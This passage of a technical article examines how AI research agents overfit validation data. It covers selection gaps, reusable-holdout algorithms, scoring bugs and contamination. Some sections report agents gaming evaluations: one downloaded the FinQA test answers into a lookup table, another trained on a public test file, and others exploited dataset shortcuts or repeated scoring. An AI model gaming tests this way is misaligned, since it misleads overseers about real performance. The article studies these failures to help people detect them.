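Brilliantov and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the gap arises because scores from independent sessions are less comparable. A single session tends to keep the same validation split throughout, so its scores are on a common scale, while each independent session designs its own split. If they are right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods among the solutions, even if the number of solutions stays the same.

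Some of their other results fit this idea. In all four comparisons on a set of 14 contests, the gap was larger when three agents worked on each contest in parallel than when one agent did. In one 12-hour comparison, using three agents instead of one raised the oracle's result from 63.2 to 70.4 but the submitted result only from 58.8 to 59.8. But three agents produce more solutions, which gives the oracle more lucky scores to pick from, so these comparisons do not distinguish between the two explanations.

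A more direct test came from their attempts to shrink the gap for independent sessions, this time with 12 hours per contest:

| Change | Submitted solution | Oracle's choice | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Stricter instructions about validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| A fixed hidden split | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |
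| A shared starting program with its own split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |

The fixed hidden split reduced the gap by only about one point, well within the uncertainty, whereas it should have closed most of the gap if different splits were the main cause. The shared starting program had a larger effect and also gave the sessions a common split, which Brilliantov and colleagues see as consistent with their explanation. But it also made the best available solutions worse, probably because sessions that start from the same program end up with similar solutions. When solutions differ less, the oracle's choice among them adds less, so the gap shrinks even if the validation scores are no better. The submitted solutions did not improve. A small selection gap is therefore a poor goal on its own, and validation methods in a loop should be judged by the test results of the solutions it submits.

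With a hidden split, the submitted result here was about one point lower, with overlapping intervals, whereas hidden splits and outside scoring added 15 points or more in AIRA2. The most likely explanation is that AIRA2's search builds new solutions from the highest-scoring old ones, so a wrong score can misdirect all later work. Independent sessions use the scores only once, to choose the final submission. The two studies also used different models and contests, and GLM 5.2 may have made fewer errors in its own scoring code. Under a hidden split, a gap of about four points to the oracle remained in both studies, which may be mostly noise that better validation could not remove.

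A hidden split also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to prepare it for each task. Brilliantov and colleagues regard theirs as an upper limit on what such splits could achieve, because they think the preparation needs a person, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that an agent could do it during setup. The split also leaves fewer examples for training, and its scores are noisy when the dataset is small. With 1,000 labelled examples, a hidden tenth has only 100, so the score of a 90% accurate solution has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

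For small datasets, an evaluator could run the cross-validation itself, running the agent's training program for each solution on the same folds with the held-out labels hidden. This would make the scores comparable and use far more of the data for scoring, but five folds would take five training runs per solution. To save computing, the evaluator could use a single hidden fold during the search and run all five only for the best solutions.

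## What happens when the same validation data is used hundreds of times?

Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise between seeds, but not the error due to which examples are in a fixed validation set. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, averaging over 100 seeds reduces that to 0.05. But for a model that is 90% accurate, the choice of 1,000 validation examples still adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, which only more examples or different ones can reduce.

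A loop that keeps the highest scores will accumulate any luck in the validation scores that favours one candidate over another. How much it can accumulate depends on whether the loop chose its candidates before or after seeing any scores.

### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a team has n finished models before it scores any of them on m validation examples. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the validation accuracy is more than ε away from the true accuracy with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to any of the n models is at most n times as large. Setting that product equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for ε gives

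√(ln(2n/δ)/(2m))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all n scores are within this distance of their true values. The table gives the distance in percentage points for δ = 5%.

| Models fixed in advance | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The number of models has little effect on the bound because it appears inside a logarithm. If the bound applied to experiment loops, a validation set of 10,000 examples could be reused almost without limit.

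### Why adaptive reuse breaks the bound

In a loop, the agent uses earlier scores on the same validation data to choose each new experiment. This *adaptive reuse* can produce errors that far exceed the bound.

Suppose coin tosses decided the labels of 1,000 validation examples, so no model can be right more than half the time on new data. An agent submits 101 lists of random guesses, and the best scores about 54%, an error of 4 points. The agent then reverses every list that scored below 50%, which makes all 101 lists slightly better than chance on these examples, and takes a majority vote on each example. The vote scores about 60%, an error of 10 points. The bound for 102 fixed candidates is 6.4 points, but it does not apply to the vote because the agent built the vote using the earlier scores, which depend on the validation labels.

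An ordinary analysis can go wrong in the same way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check individual features and to score the classifier.

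The bound holds again if n counts every candidate the agent might have submitted, not only those it did submit. With 1,000 examples, each score has 1,001 possible values, so 100 scores can form 1,001¹⁰⁰ different sequences, and each could lead the agent to a different model. Using that n gives a distance of 59 points, which is too large to be useful. If the loop returns only yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences and the distance falls to 19 points. It falls further if the answer is nearly always no. Giving the agent less information about the validation data therefore allows the data to be reused more times.

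### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst also has a second dataset to use freely, normally the training set. Each time the analyst submits a candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the candidate's average score on both datasets.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the score on the analyst's own data. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
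3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces a budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that the two scores are close. The noise also ensures that replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probabilities of the answers, a property called *differential privacy*. Because the answers depend so little on individual examples, the analyst has little chance of overfitting to the holdout set.

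If the holdout set is large enough, then with high probability every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget of overfitted candidates runs out. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. But the constants in the proof are so large that guaranteeing 100 answers to within 5 points, with a budget of ten overfitted candidates and δ = 5%, takes about 55 million examples.

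The algorithm can work with far less data than that. In the random-label experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% accuracy. When they gave 20 of the features a weak but real relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In a machine-learning loop, the training set can be a poor choice for the second dataset. Large neural networks often score almost perfectly on their training data, so the gap between training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold for nearly every candidate and use up the budget. The proof holds for any second dataset, so a loop could instead use an ordinary validation set for the search and access a separate holdout set only through Thresholdout.

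### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set themselves an easier problem. A competition leaderboard needs an accurate score for the best submission so far, but not for every submission. Their algorithm uses a step size η, such as one percentage point:

1. Calculate the new submission's error on the hidden labels.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
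3. Otherwise, publish the old best error again.

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the published figure can improve in steps of η only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of possible score sequences, so a bound can cover every candidate that any agent could reach. With n submissions, m examples and a well-chosen η, the published best score is off by at most the order of (ln(nm)/m)^(1/3). No algorithm can guarantee a deviation smaller than the order of √(ln(n)/m), even for candidates fixed in advance.

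With 1,000 submissions and a step of 2 points, this guarantee requires about 355,000 examples to keep the published score within 5 points of the true score with 95% probability. For 1,000 fixed candidates, about 2,100 examples are enough.

The Ladder did well in two tests by Blum and Hardt. They attacked an ordinary leaderboard with submissions designed to inflate its scores, and the scores quickly became less accurate. Under the same attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, it produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own system.

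A competitor with several accounts can collect more information, because each account has its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten research agents that share their notes can collect extra information in much the same way, so giving them one common ladder is safer.

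The Ladder does not protect against lucky training seeds, so a loop that compares recipes still needs repeat runs.

### How much feedback do research agents need?

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested these ideas on Claude Opus agents. The agents worked on eight tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, generating small images, modelling text, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it for scoring on validation data they could not open. The researchers measured the models' true performance on a holdout set that the agents never queried.

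In one experiment, the agents got only one bit of feedback per submission, which told them whether the model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, their holdout scores matched or slightly exceeded those of agents that saw full scores. With three runs per condition, a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between strategies whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit.

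One-bit feedback also makes the bound usable. The researchers decided in advance to allow 50 queries and to stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 can have fallen anywhere among the remaining 49 queries. If N is the number of ways this can happen, the validation accuracy is within

√(ln(2N/δ′)/(2m))

of the true accuracy. Here δ′ is 0.05/7, which divides a total error probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements. With m = 5,000 examples, this gives:

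| Improvement | Possible histories (N) | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

For 50 models fixed in advance, the half-width would be 2.8 points, so choosing models adaptively less than doubles the half-width. A longer search needs more data. With 500 queries and 20 improvements, the half-width is 9.2 points for 5,000 examples and 2.9 points for 50,000.

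A tighter inequality for classification accuracy reduced the interval half-widths in the actual runs to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. In some searches, the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which is strong evidence that those searches made real progress.

The guarantee holds only if the validation examples are independent draws from the population the team cares about, which rules out repeated scans of the same patients. The loss must also have fixed upper and lower bounds, so the intervals cover only the five classification tasks. Finally, the team must set the limits on queries and improvements before the search starts.

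The agent must also have no other source of information about the validation data. A language model that memorised the validation examples during training would violate this condition. Bertran and colleagues argue that their agents probably did not rely on memorised data, because the agents started with mediocre models and improved over many experiments. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the researchers recommend repeating the test on data collected after the language model's training ended.

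### Can a fresh agent repeat the result from a short note?

Bertran and colleagues also measured how much information the finished strategies contained. They had an agent condense the strategy behind every model that set a new best validation score in the runs with full scores into a note of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received this note and the training data, but no validation data and no code or logs from the search. One of the longer notes, for CIFAR-10, listed little more than the network's layers, the dropout rate, the learning rate and the batch size.

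If a strategy had worked only because it fitted quirks of the validation set, a fresh agent with such a short note should have been unable to repeat its score. The fresh agents succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and at the same number with 64-token notes. The failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the text task, performance held up with 16-token notes but dropped sharply with eight-token notes, which had no room for settings such as the batch size.

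However, the test was lenient, because a fresh agent passed if its validation score was at most 5% worse than the original in relative terms. Fresh agents given a blank note reached 91.1% on the film reviews and 79.2% on the census data. The best models scored about 94% and 82%, so the agents with blank notes would also have passed. The successes on those two tasks, 8 of the 38, are therefore weak evidence that the notes captured the strategies.

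The formal guarantee for the notes is weak too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a 32-token note is about 20 points. It also applies only to the fresh agent's model, not the original.

The researchers then encouraged overfitting to check that the test could fail. They let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, in relative terms. Fresh agents with 128-token notes failed to reproduce any of these 38 checkpoints, and also failed at 6 of the other 64.

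That amounts to perfect detection with a 9% false-alarm rate, but the overfitting was blatant because the agents had trained directly on validation examples. When the validation and holdout scores differ by more than 10%, a fresh agent that matches the holdout score will nearly always miss the validation score by more than the permitted 5%. The test provides little information about overfitting of one or two points. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use. In the runs where agents weren't encouraged to overfit, validation and holdout scores stayed close together, so the three failures probably came from notes that left out something important.

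### Why do real searches overfit less than they could?

The theory describes what an agent could do in the worst case. Bertran and colleagues cite two large 2019 studies that found much less overfitting in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whose original test sets researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. This suggests that the new examples were harder in some way and that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause of the drop.

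In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared the public leaderboards of over 100 Kaggle contests with the final rankings on separate data and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Competing models make similar predictions. A thousand models that mostly agree offer far fewer chances to fit the validation set than a thousand unrelated ones.
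- Many benchmarks have many classes. When a prediction is wrong, the score does not reveal which of the other classes is right, so an attack learns less from each query.
- People use feedback in limited ways. They tend to build on recent results and stay near their starting point, instead of combining hundreds of scores as in the majority-vote example.
- Successful strategies are short. If a few dozen tokens can describe the winning recipe, the search can't have built much detail from the validation set into it.

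These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes. They also describe usual behaviour, which is not guaranteed. The Kaggle contestants knew that a separate dataset would decide the final ranking, so overfitting the public one would not have helped them. An agent rewarded for its validation score lacks this reason to avoid overfitting, and the agents studied by Wen and colleagues did find ways to exploit repeated scoring.

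### Gaps after 100 experiments

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores for six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent had 100 experiments per task and saw only validation scores. The benchmark's software then picked the version with the best validation score and ran it once on a hidden test set. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and attempted each task three times.

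The table shows improvements over the starting program, generally as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible scores. The gap is the average absolute difference between the validation and test improvements.

| Agent | Test improvement | Validation-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 |
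| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 |

The gaps are between 13% and 30% of the test improvements. They are absolute differences, so they include cases where the test score was higher, and sampling noise would produce a gap even without overfitting. The average overstatement can't be larger than the gap and may be much smaller. Most of these agents' gains on validation data were therefore real, although Zou and colleagues count test results below the baseline as zero, which raises the average improvements somewhat.

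### A search scored on later data

Overfitting is more likely when the validation set is small. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) adapted Karpathy's autoresearch to economic forecasting. Claude Code searched for better ways to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total, all scored by forecast error on the same 65 quarters. Each search ran more than three times as many experiments as there were data points.

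Shin kept autoresearch's single editable file, fixed scoring code and log of attempts, and added a final test on later data. After the searches ended, he assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each final method on it once. The table shows forecast errors divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasters, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search data | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
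|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Searches 1 and 2 kept about 39% of their gains in the later period, and search 3 did worse than the simple average. Search 3 had gained more than search 1 on the search data, so choosing between them by search score alone would have picked the wrong one. But the pandemic also made the later period unusual. With the four quarters of 2020 excluded, search 1 kept almost all of its gain.

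The later data cover only 36 quarters, so none of these results is firm. The one-sided p-values for beating the simple average are 0.18 for search 1 and 0.13 for search 2. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from revised growth figures, search 3's ratio on the later data improved from 1.089 to 0.962, while the other two barely changed. He also warns that the language model's training data may have included information about the later years.

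### New data, coarser feedback or a third set

A team that wants to report a result needs a third data set, used to score the chosen method once, after the search. Shin notes that if the team revises the method in response to that score and tests it on the same set again, the set becomes part of the search. A third set may help less in choosing the winner, since AIRA2 chose about equally well with its search split and with an unseen one.

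Coarser feedback is most useful when an agent will query a small validation set many times, especially if it controls the exact predictions it submits. It had no measurable downside in the one-bit experiment. A loop should still require a minimum margin before it reports "improved", because otherwise a model can be rewarded for getting a single extra example right.

New validation data is the best remedy when examples are easy to obtain, as they are for text or simulations. It becomes urgent when the labels have leaked or when validation scores begin to exceed those on the third set. If both sets have 5,000 examples and accuracy is about 90%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a gap of 1.5 points or more suggests overfitting. The team should run this check rarely and hide the result from the agent. It must also rescore the incumbent on the new data,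 because the new examples may be easier or harder.

When labelled data is scarce, splitting it into fresh sets can give a looser error bound than reusing all of it. Suppose a team has 10,000 examples and plans 100 experiments. If it uses 1,000 new examples for each batch of ten experiments, and fixes each batch before scoring it, the bound is 6.4 points. If it reuses all 10,000 with one-bit feedback and stops after ten improvements, the bound is 4.1 points.

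## Which errors survive repetition, cross-validation and medians?

New seeds and new validation examples help because their errors vary from one draw to the next and so average out. Other errors push every score the same way. A run's score has three parts:

observed score = true quality + systematic error + noise

Averaging k independent runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k and leaves the other two parts unchanged.

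Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, but a mistake in its data-loading code puts some validation examples into the training set. This leak adds 2 points to each of the candidate's runs. If σ is 1.5 points on both sides, a team would find roughly this:

| Runs per side | Typical 95% interval for the gain | Chance that the interval includes the true gain of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 to 6.2 | 84% |
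| 5 | 0.1 to 3.9 | 44% |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.6 to 2.4 | almost 0% |

With one run per side, the team would usually conclude that it can't tell the two programs apart, but with 20 it would almost always report a gain of about 2 points with strong statistical support. The scores really do differ in this case, and a significance test can't show more than that.

Every run is 2 points too high, so the median is too. Cross-validation doesn't help either if the faulty code leaks examples from whichever fold is left out.

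A leak that added 2 points to the baseline as well would cancel out of the comparison. The harmful errors are those that differ between candidates, because a loop selects for them just as it selects for luck. If they have a standard deviation of s across candidates and are unrelated to the true effects, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real becomes

τ²/(τ² + s² + σ²/k)

More runs shrink only the last term. If s equals τ, at most half of the winner's gain is real, however many runs the loop makes. That share could be much lower if the agent notices a flaw and starts looking for changes that exploit it.

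### A bug that made every prediction perfect

The faulty scoring code in AIRA2 came from an agent working on a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. The contest scores predictions by log-loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 1.10 for giving each of the three outcomes an equal chance.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced the error to a mismatch between two lines of code. The agent meant to convert the outcomes to the numbers 0, 1 and 2, as it wrote in a comment, but its code produced the column names. The agent then configured the scoring function for numeric outcomes. Because no outcome matched, the function returned 0.0 for any predictions, without an error message.

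Each of five folds would give a log-loss of 0, and so would each of a hundred seeds. The measured noise would also be zero, which would make the result look unusually reliable. Log-loss can't go below 0, so no later candidate could beat this score, and a search that used it would keep an unremarkable model as its incumbent until time ran out.

AIRA2's outside scoring would have prevented this bug, although an outside scorer can have its own bugs. Scoring some deliberately useless predictions is an easy extra check. Predictions that give all three outcomes equal probability should score 1.10, so a result of 0.0 would have exposed the fault in seconds.

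### Answers the agent could find or remember

Outside scoring with hidden labels does not help when the answers are available elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, the set of 20 machine-learning tasks, with three seeds per task. AIRA2 beat the published record on 11 tasks. They then read the code of those solutions by hand and found problems in five.

The worst case was on FinQA, a test of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a record of 0.78. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, all three seeds that beat the record had trained on a public file that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. Agreement between seeds did not show that the scores were valid, because the same agent found the same shortcut each time.

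The other three cases were less clear-cut. On two tasks about how the meanings of sentences relate, the agent picked models that others had already trained for a nearly identical task. This revealed nothing meant to be secret, but most of the performance came from the earlier training. On APPS, a test of writing programs, the agent's runs with every seed used a coding model whose training data probably included APPS or similar problems.

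The six clean results were mostly on tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting molecular properties. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that every record-beating solution to a language or coding task raised some concern, but their own list of clean results includes Winogrande, a language task.

The APPS case is an example of *contamination*, where a model saw the test material during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Someone reading the agent's code can see which model it used, but not what that model had memorised.

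The research agent can be contaminated too. Many winning solutions to old Kaggle contests are public, so the language model behind AIRA2 may have been trained on them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that longer searches could give it more chances to reproduce a memorized solution. The test score would still be correct, and useful to a company that wanted a good model for the task, but it would not reliably measure how well the agent does new research. Hambardzumyan and colleagues recommend private benchmarks for that purpose, and newly written questions would also work.

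### Shortcuts that passed a test on different data

A dataset can also contain a pattern that reveals the answers even if no one leaked them. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, the agents found shortcuts in two of the three datasets. In those two, the task was to judge whether a proposed solution was correct, with a weaker model's judgements as the only labels.

For the maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. It could therefore label solutions by counting answers, without the weak model's labels or any mathematical ability in the strong model. For the coding problems, the researchers had taken solutions from several language models so that no single writing style would dominate. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were right more often.

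Agents also wrote and ran tests for the coding solutions. That is a sensible way to check code, but it provides no evidence on the research question of how to learn from a weak teacher.

Wen and colleagues prepared a second test set for each task to catch methods that fitted only the original data. The maths set used AIME competition problems, and the coding set used harder problems from the same collection as the original. High-scoring methods that relied on dataset patterns passed both, probably because the new sets changed the problems but not the way the researchers had assembled the solutions. For example, a rule that picks the most common answer works on both sets of maths problems if that answer is usually right in both.

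The researchers therefore ran the main search on the third dataset, chat preferences, which had proved harder to exploit. They used maths and coding only to test whether the resulting ideas carried over, allowing new settings but no changes to the method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives the top method's scores as 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where 1 means closing the whole gap between the weak and strong models. Most of the existing methods scored around 0.2. A second idea, which relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, worked on maths but failed on coding, where those judgements were much worse.

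### When people and the metric disagree

A correctly computed score on clean data can still measure the wrong thing. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, looked for this problem in a version of autoresearch and reported the results in *When does autoresearch need a human?* (2026).

Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve a small chat model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. The metric was the share of held-out pairs in which training had shifted the model towards the better answer. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

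Of the agent's 50 experiments, 45 ran. Only one run scored above 0.500, and the agent could not reproduce its score of 0.508. The agent's final recipe scored 0.492. A researcher then asked the same model to review the experiments and suggest something new. It proposed training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and using only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. These changes raised the score to 0.628, and doubling the number of added weights raised it to 0.648.

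Prolific then had 305 people compare answers from these models without knowing which model wrote each one. They made 1,507 judgements across 50 prompts. The win rates below leave out ties, and the overall strength combines all ten pairings of the five models.

| Model | Metric | Wins against untrained model (95% interval) | Overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.500 | | 0.81 |
| A: default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2 to 61.0) | 0.86 |
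| B: agent's own best | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2 to 60.8) | 1.04 |
| C: added weights, clearer pairs | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6 to 74.2) | 1.17 |
| D: as C, with more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9 to 67.9) | 1.11 |

Prolific emphasises two disagreements between the metric and people. The metric rated A and B below the untrained model, while people slightly preferred A and B. The metric also put D first, while the overall ranking put C first. Both disagreements are within noise. When people compared C and D directly, they chose D 52.1% of the time (interval 43.2% to 60.9%), so if anything they agreed with the metric. Prolific's technical report, *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, calls C and D statistically separable, but its table marks that pairing as noisy.

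Recipes C and D scored 0.136 and 0.156 higher than recipe B on the metric, yet they won only 51.2% and 46.4% of their comparisons with it, or 123 of 252 combined. The judges showed no detectable preference for C and D despite their much higher scores, although the intervals are consistent with a modest one.

The metric was still a useful rough guide, since the two models with much higher scores were the only ones that clearly beat the untrained model. Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and people's overall ranking of the four trained models, but a random order would match at least that well one time in six.

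Prolific's explanation is that GPT-4 chose the better answer in each training pair. GPT-4 tends to favour long, structured answers, so a model can raise its score by becoming more like GPT-4 than people want. The evidence is mixed. Many participants complained about padding, but the most common theme in their comments was a preference for more detail. The higher-scoring model's answers were 1.39 times as long as the other's where people agreed with the metric, but only 1.23 times where they disagreed. Some failures were unrelated to style, such as recipe D repeating the same lines over and over when asked for a haiku.

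Prolific retrained each recipe for longer before showing its answers to people, but the metric values match those from the search, so the judges may have rated somewhat different models from the ones the metric scored. Each recipe also seems to have been retrained only once, so luck in training could explain some of the differences. More seeds would fix that second problem, but they would not show whether agreement with GPT-4 is the right goal.

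### An idea that did not transfer to production

An improvement can be real on a small model and disappear on a large one. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different dataset of chat preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise.

This method scored 0.78 in the original experiments, below the winner's 0.97, though The Decoder describes it as the winning method. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the strong model's preference between the two answers as evidence, and then trains on the corrected labels.

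According to Wen and colleagues, the strong model's preferences on the production data were too faint to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw those preferences out because they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single word and did not, for example, let it reason first. They also think their agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular data and models used in the search.

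Nobody can tell from this result which change mattered, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. The result also has no confidence interval, so a gain of a point or two may still be possible. On the other hand, 0.5 was the best of several configurations, so it is a slightly favorable estimate.

### Which check finds which error?

Each of these errors needs a check that changes the part of the experiment where the error lies.

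| Error | Checks that could reveal it | Checks that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the scoring code | Code review; a separate scorer; useless predictions | More seeds or folds with the same code |
| Test answers in the training data | Review of code and downloads; newly written questions | Hidden labels, if the test set is public |
| Contamination in pretraining | Private or recent data | Code review |
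| Shortcut in the dataset | A dataset that other people built in a different way | Harder questions assembled in the same way |
| Wrong metric | A second metric, or human judges | More validation data with the same kind of labels |
| Dependence on one model | Other models, including larger ones | More seeds of the original model |

Independent reimplementation can catch several of these errors. Another person or agent rewrites the program from a description of the method, without seeing the original code. If the gain disappears, it may have come from a bug or from a detail that the description left out. The fresh agents that worked from short notes in the previous section did something similar. But a second program that uses the same dataset can exploit the same shortcut, and it will get the same false score if it relies on the same faulty scoring code. Whoever reimplements the method should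 therefore replace the dataset and scoring code too.

Code review takes time, and a loop can produce hundreds of candidates. Reviewing the winners first makes sense because selection favours candidates with inflated scores. But reviewers who check only surprisingly good results miss bugs that lower scores and cause good ideas to be discarded.

### Three further tests in the August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues built several of these checks into their study of agents that trained bad behaviours out of small models. The checks differ in how independent they were of the search:

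| Test | What was new | Use in selection |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five search benchmarks per behaviour | | Guided the search |
| Held-out benchmark | Scenarios, dataset or format | Chose among the leading methods for the next two tests |
| Petri audits | Conversations that another model made up | None |
| Larger models | A model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | None, but scored on the held-out benchmark |

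The researchers first used the held-out benchmark to test the top method on each leaderboard, which they had ranked by the search benchmarks alone. That method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours, and selection on held-out scores could not have biased this result. The researchers then chose methods by held-out score, and they point out that the benchmark was a validation set for these methods.

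The chosen methods kept their advantage when the researchers applied them to larger models, which is good evidence that the gains did not depend on one small network. But the main comparison used the same benchmark that the researchers had used to choose the methods. If that benchmark contained a shortcut, a method chosen because it exploited the shortcut could do well at both sizes.

The Petri audits are the cleanest test. Each conversation lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10. The advantage over untrained models, described earlier, also held for the larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so anything it consistently misses would affect all of these scores. Human ratings of a sample of the conversations would help rule that out.

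In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Petri scores guided Sonnet's search, so Petri was no longer an independent measure of the results. Sonnet's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of more than 50 validation scores. The researchers guarded against one systematic error by rejecting methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, since such a model might behave well only during tests.

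Using several search benchmarks also seems to have helped. When agents optimised only one, the improvement did not generalise. The main score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if there is no improvement on any one benchmark, so a method could not score well by exploiting a flaw in just one.

The check for lost abilities was weaker. The evaluator rejected a method only if its confidence interval on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every drop passed. If these changes were independent noise, all ten would be negative about once in a thousand times. Some comparisons share an untrained model, so that figure exaggerates the evidence, but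 the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.
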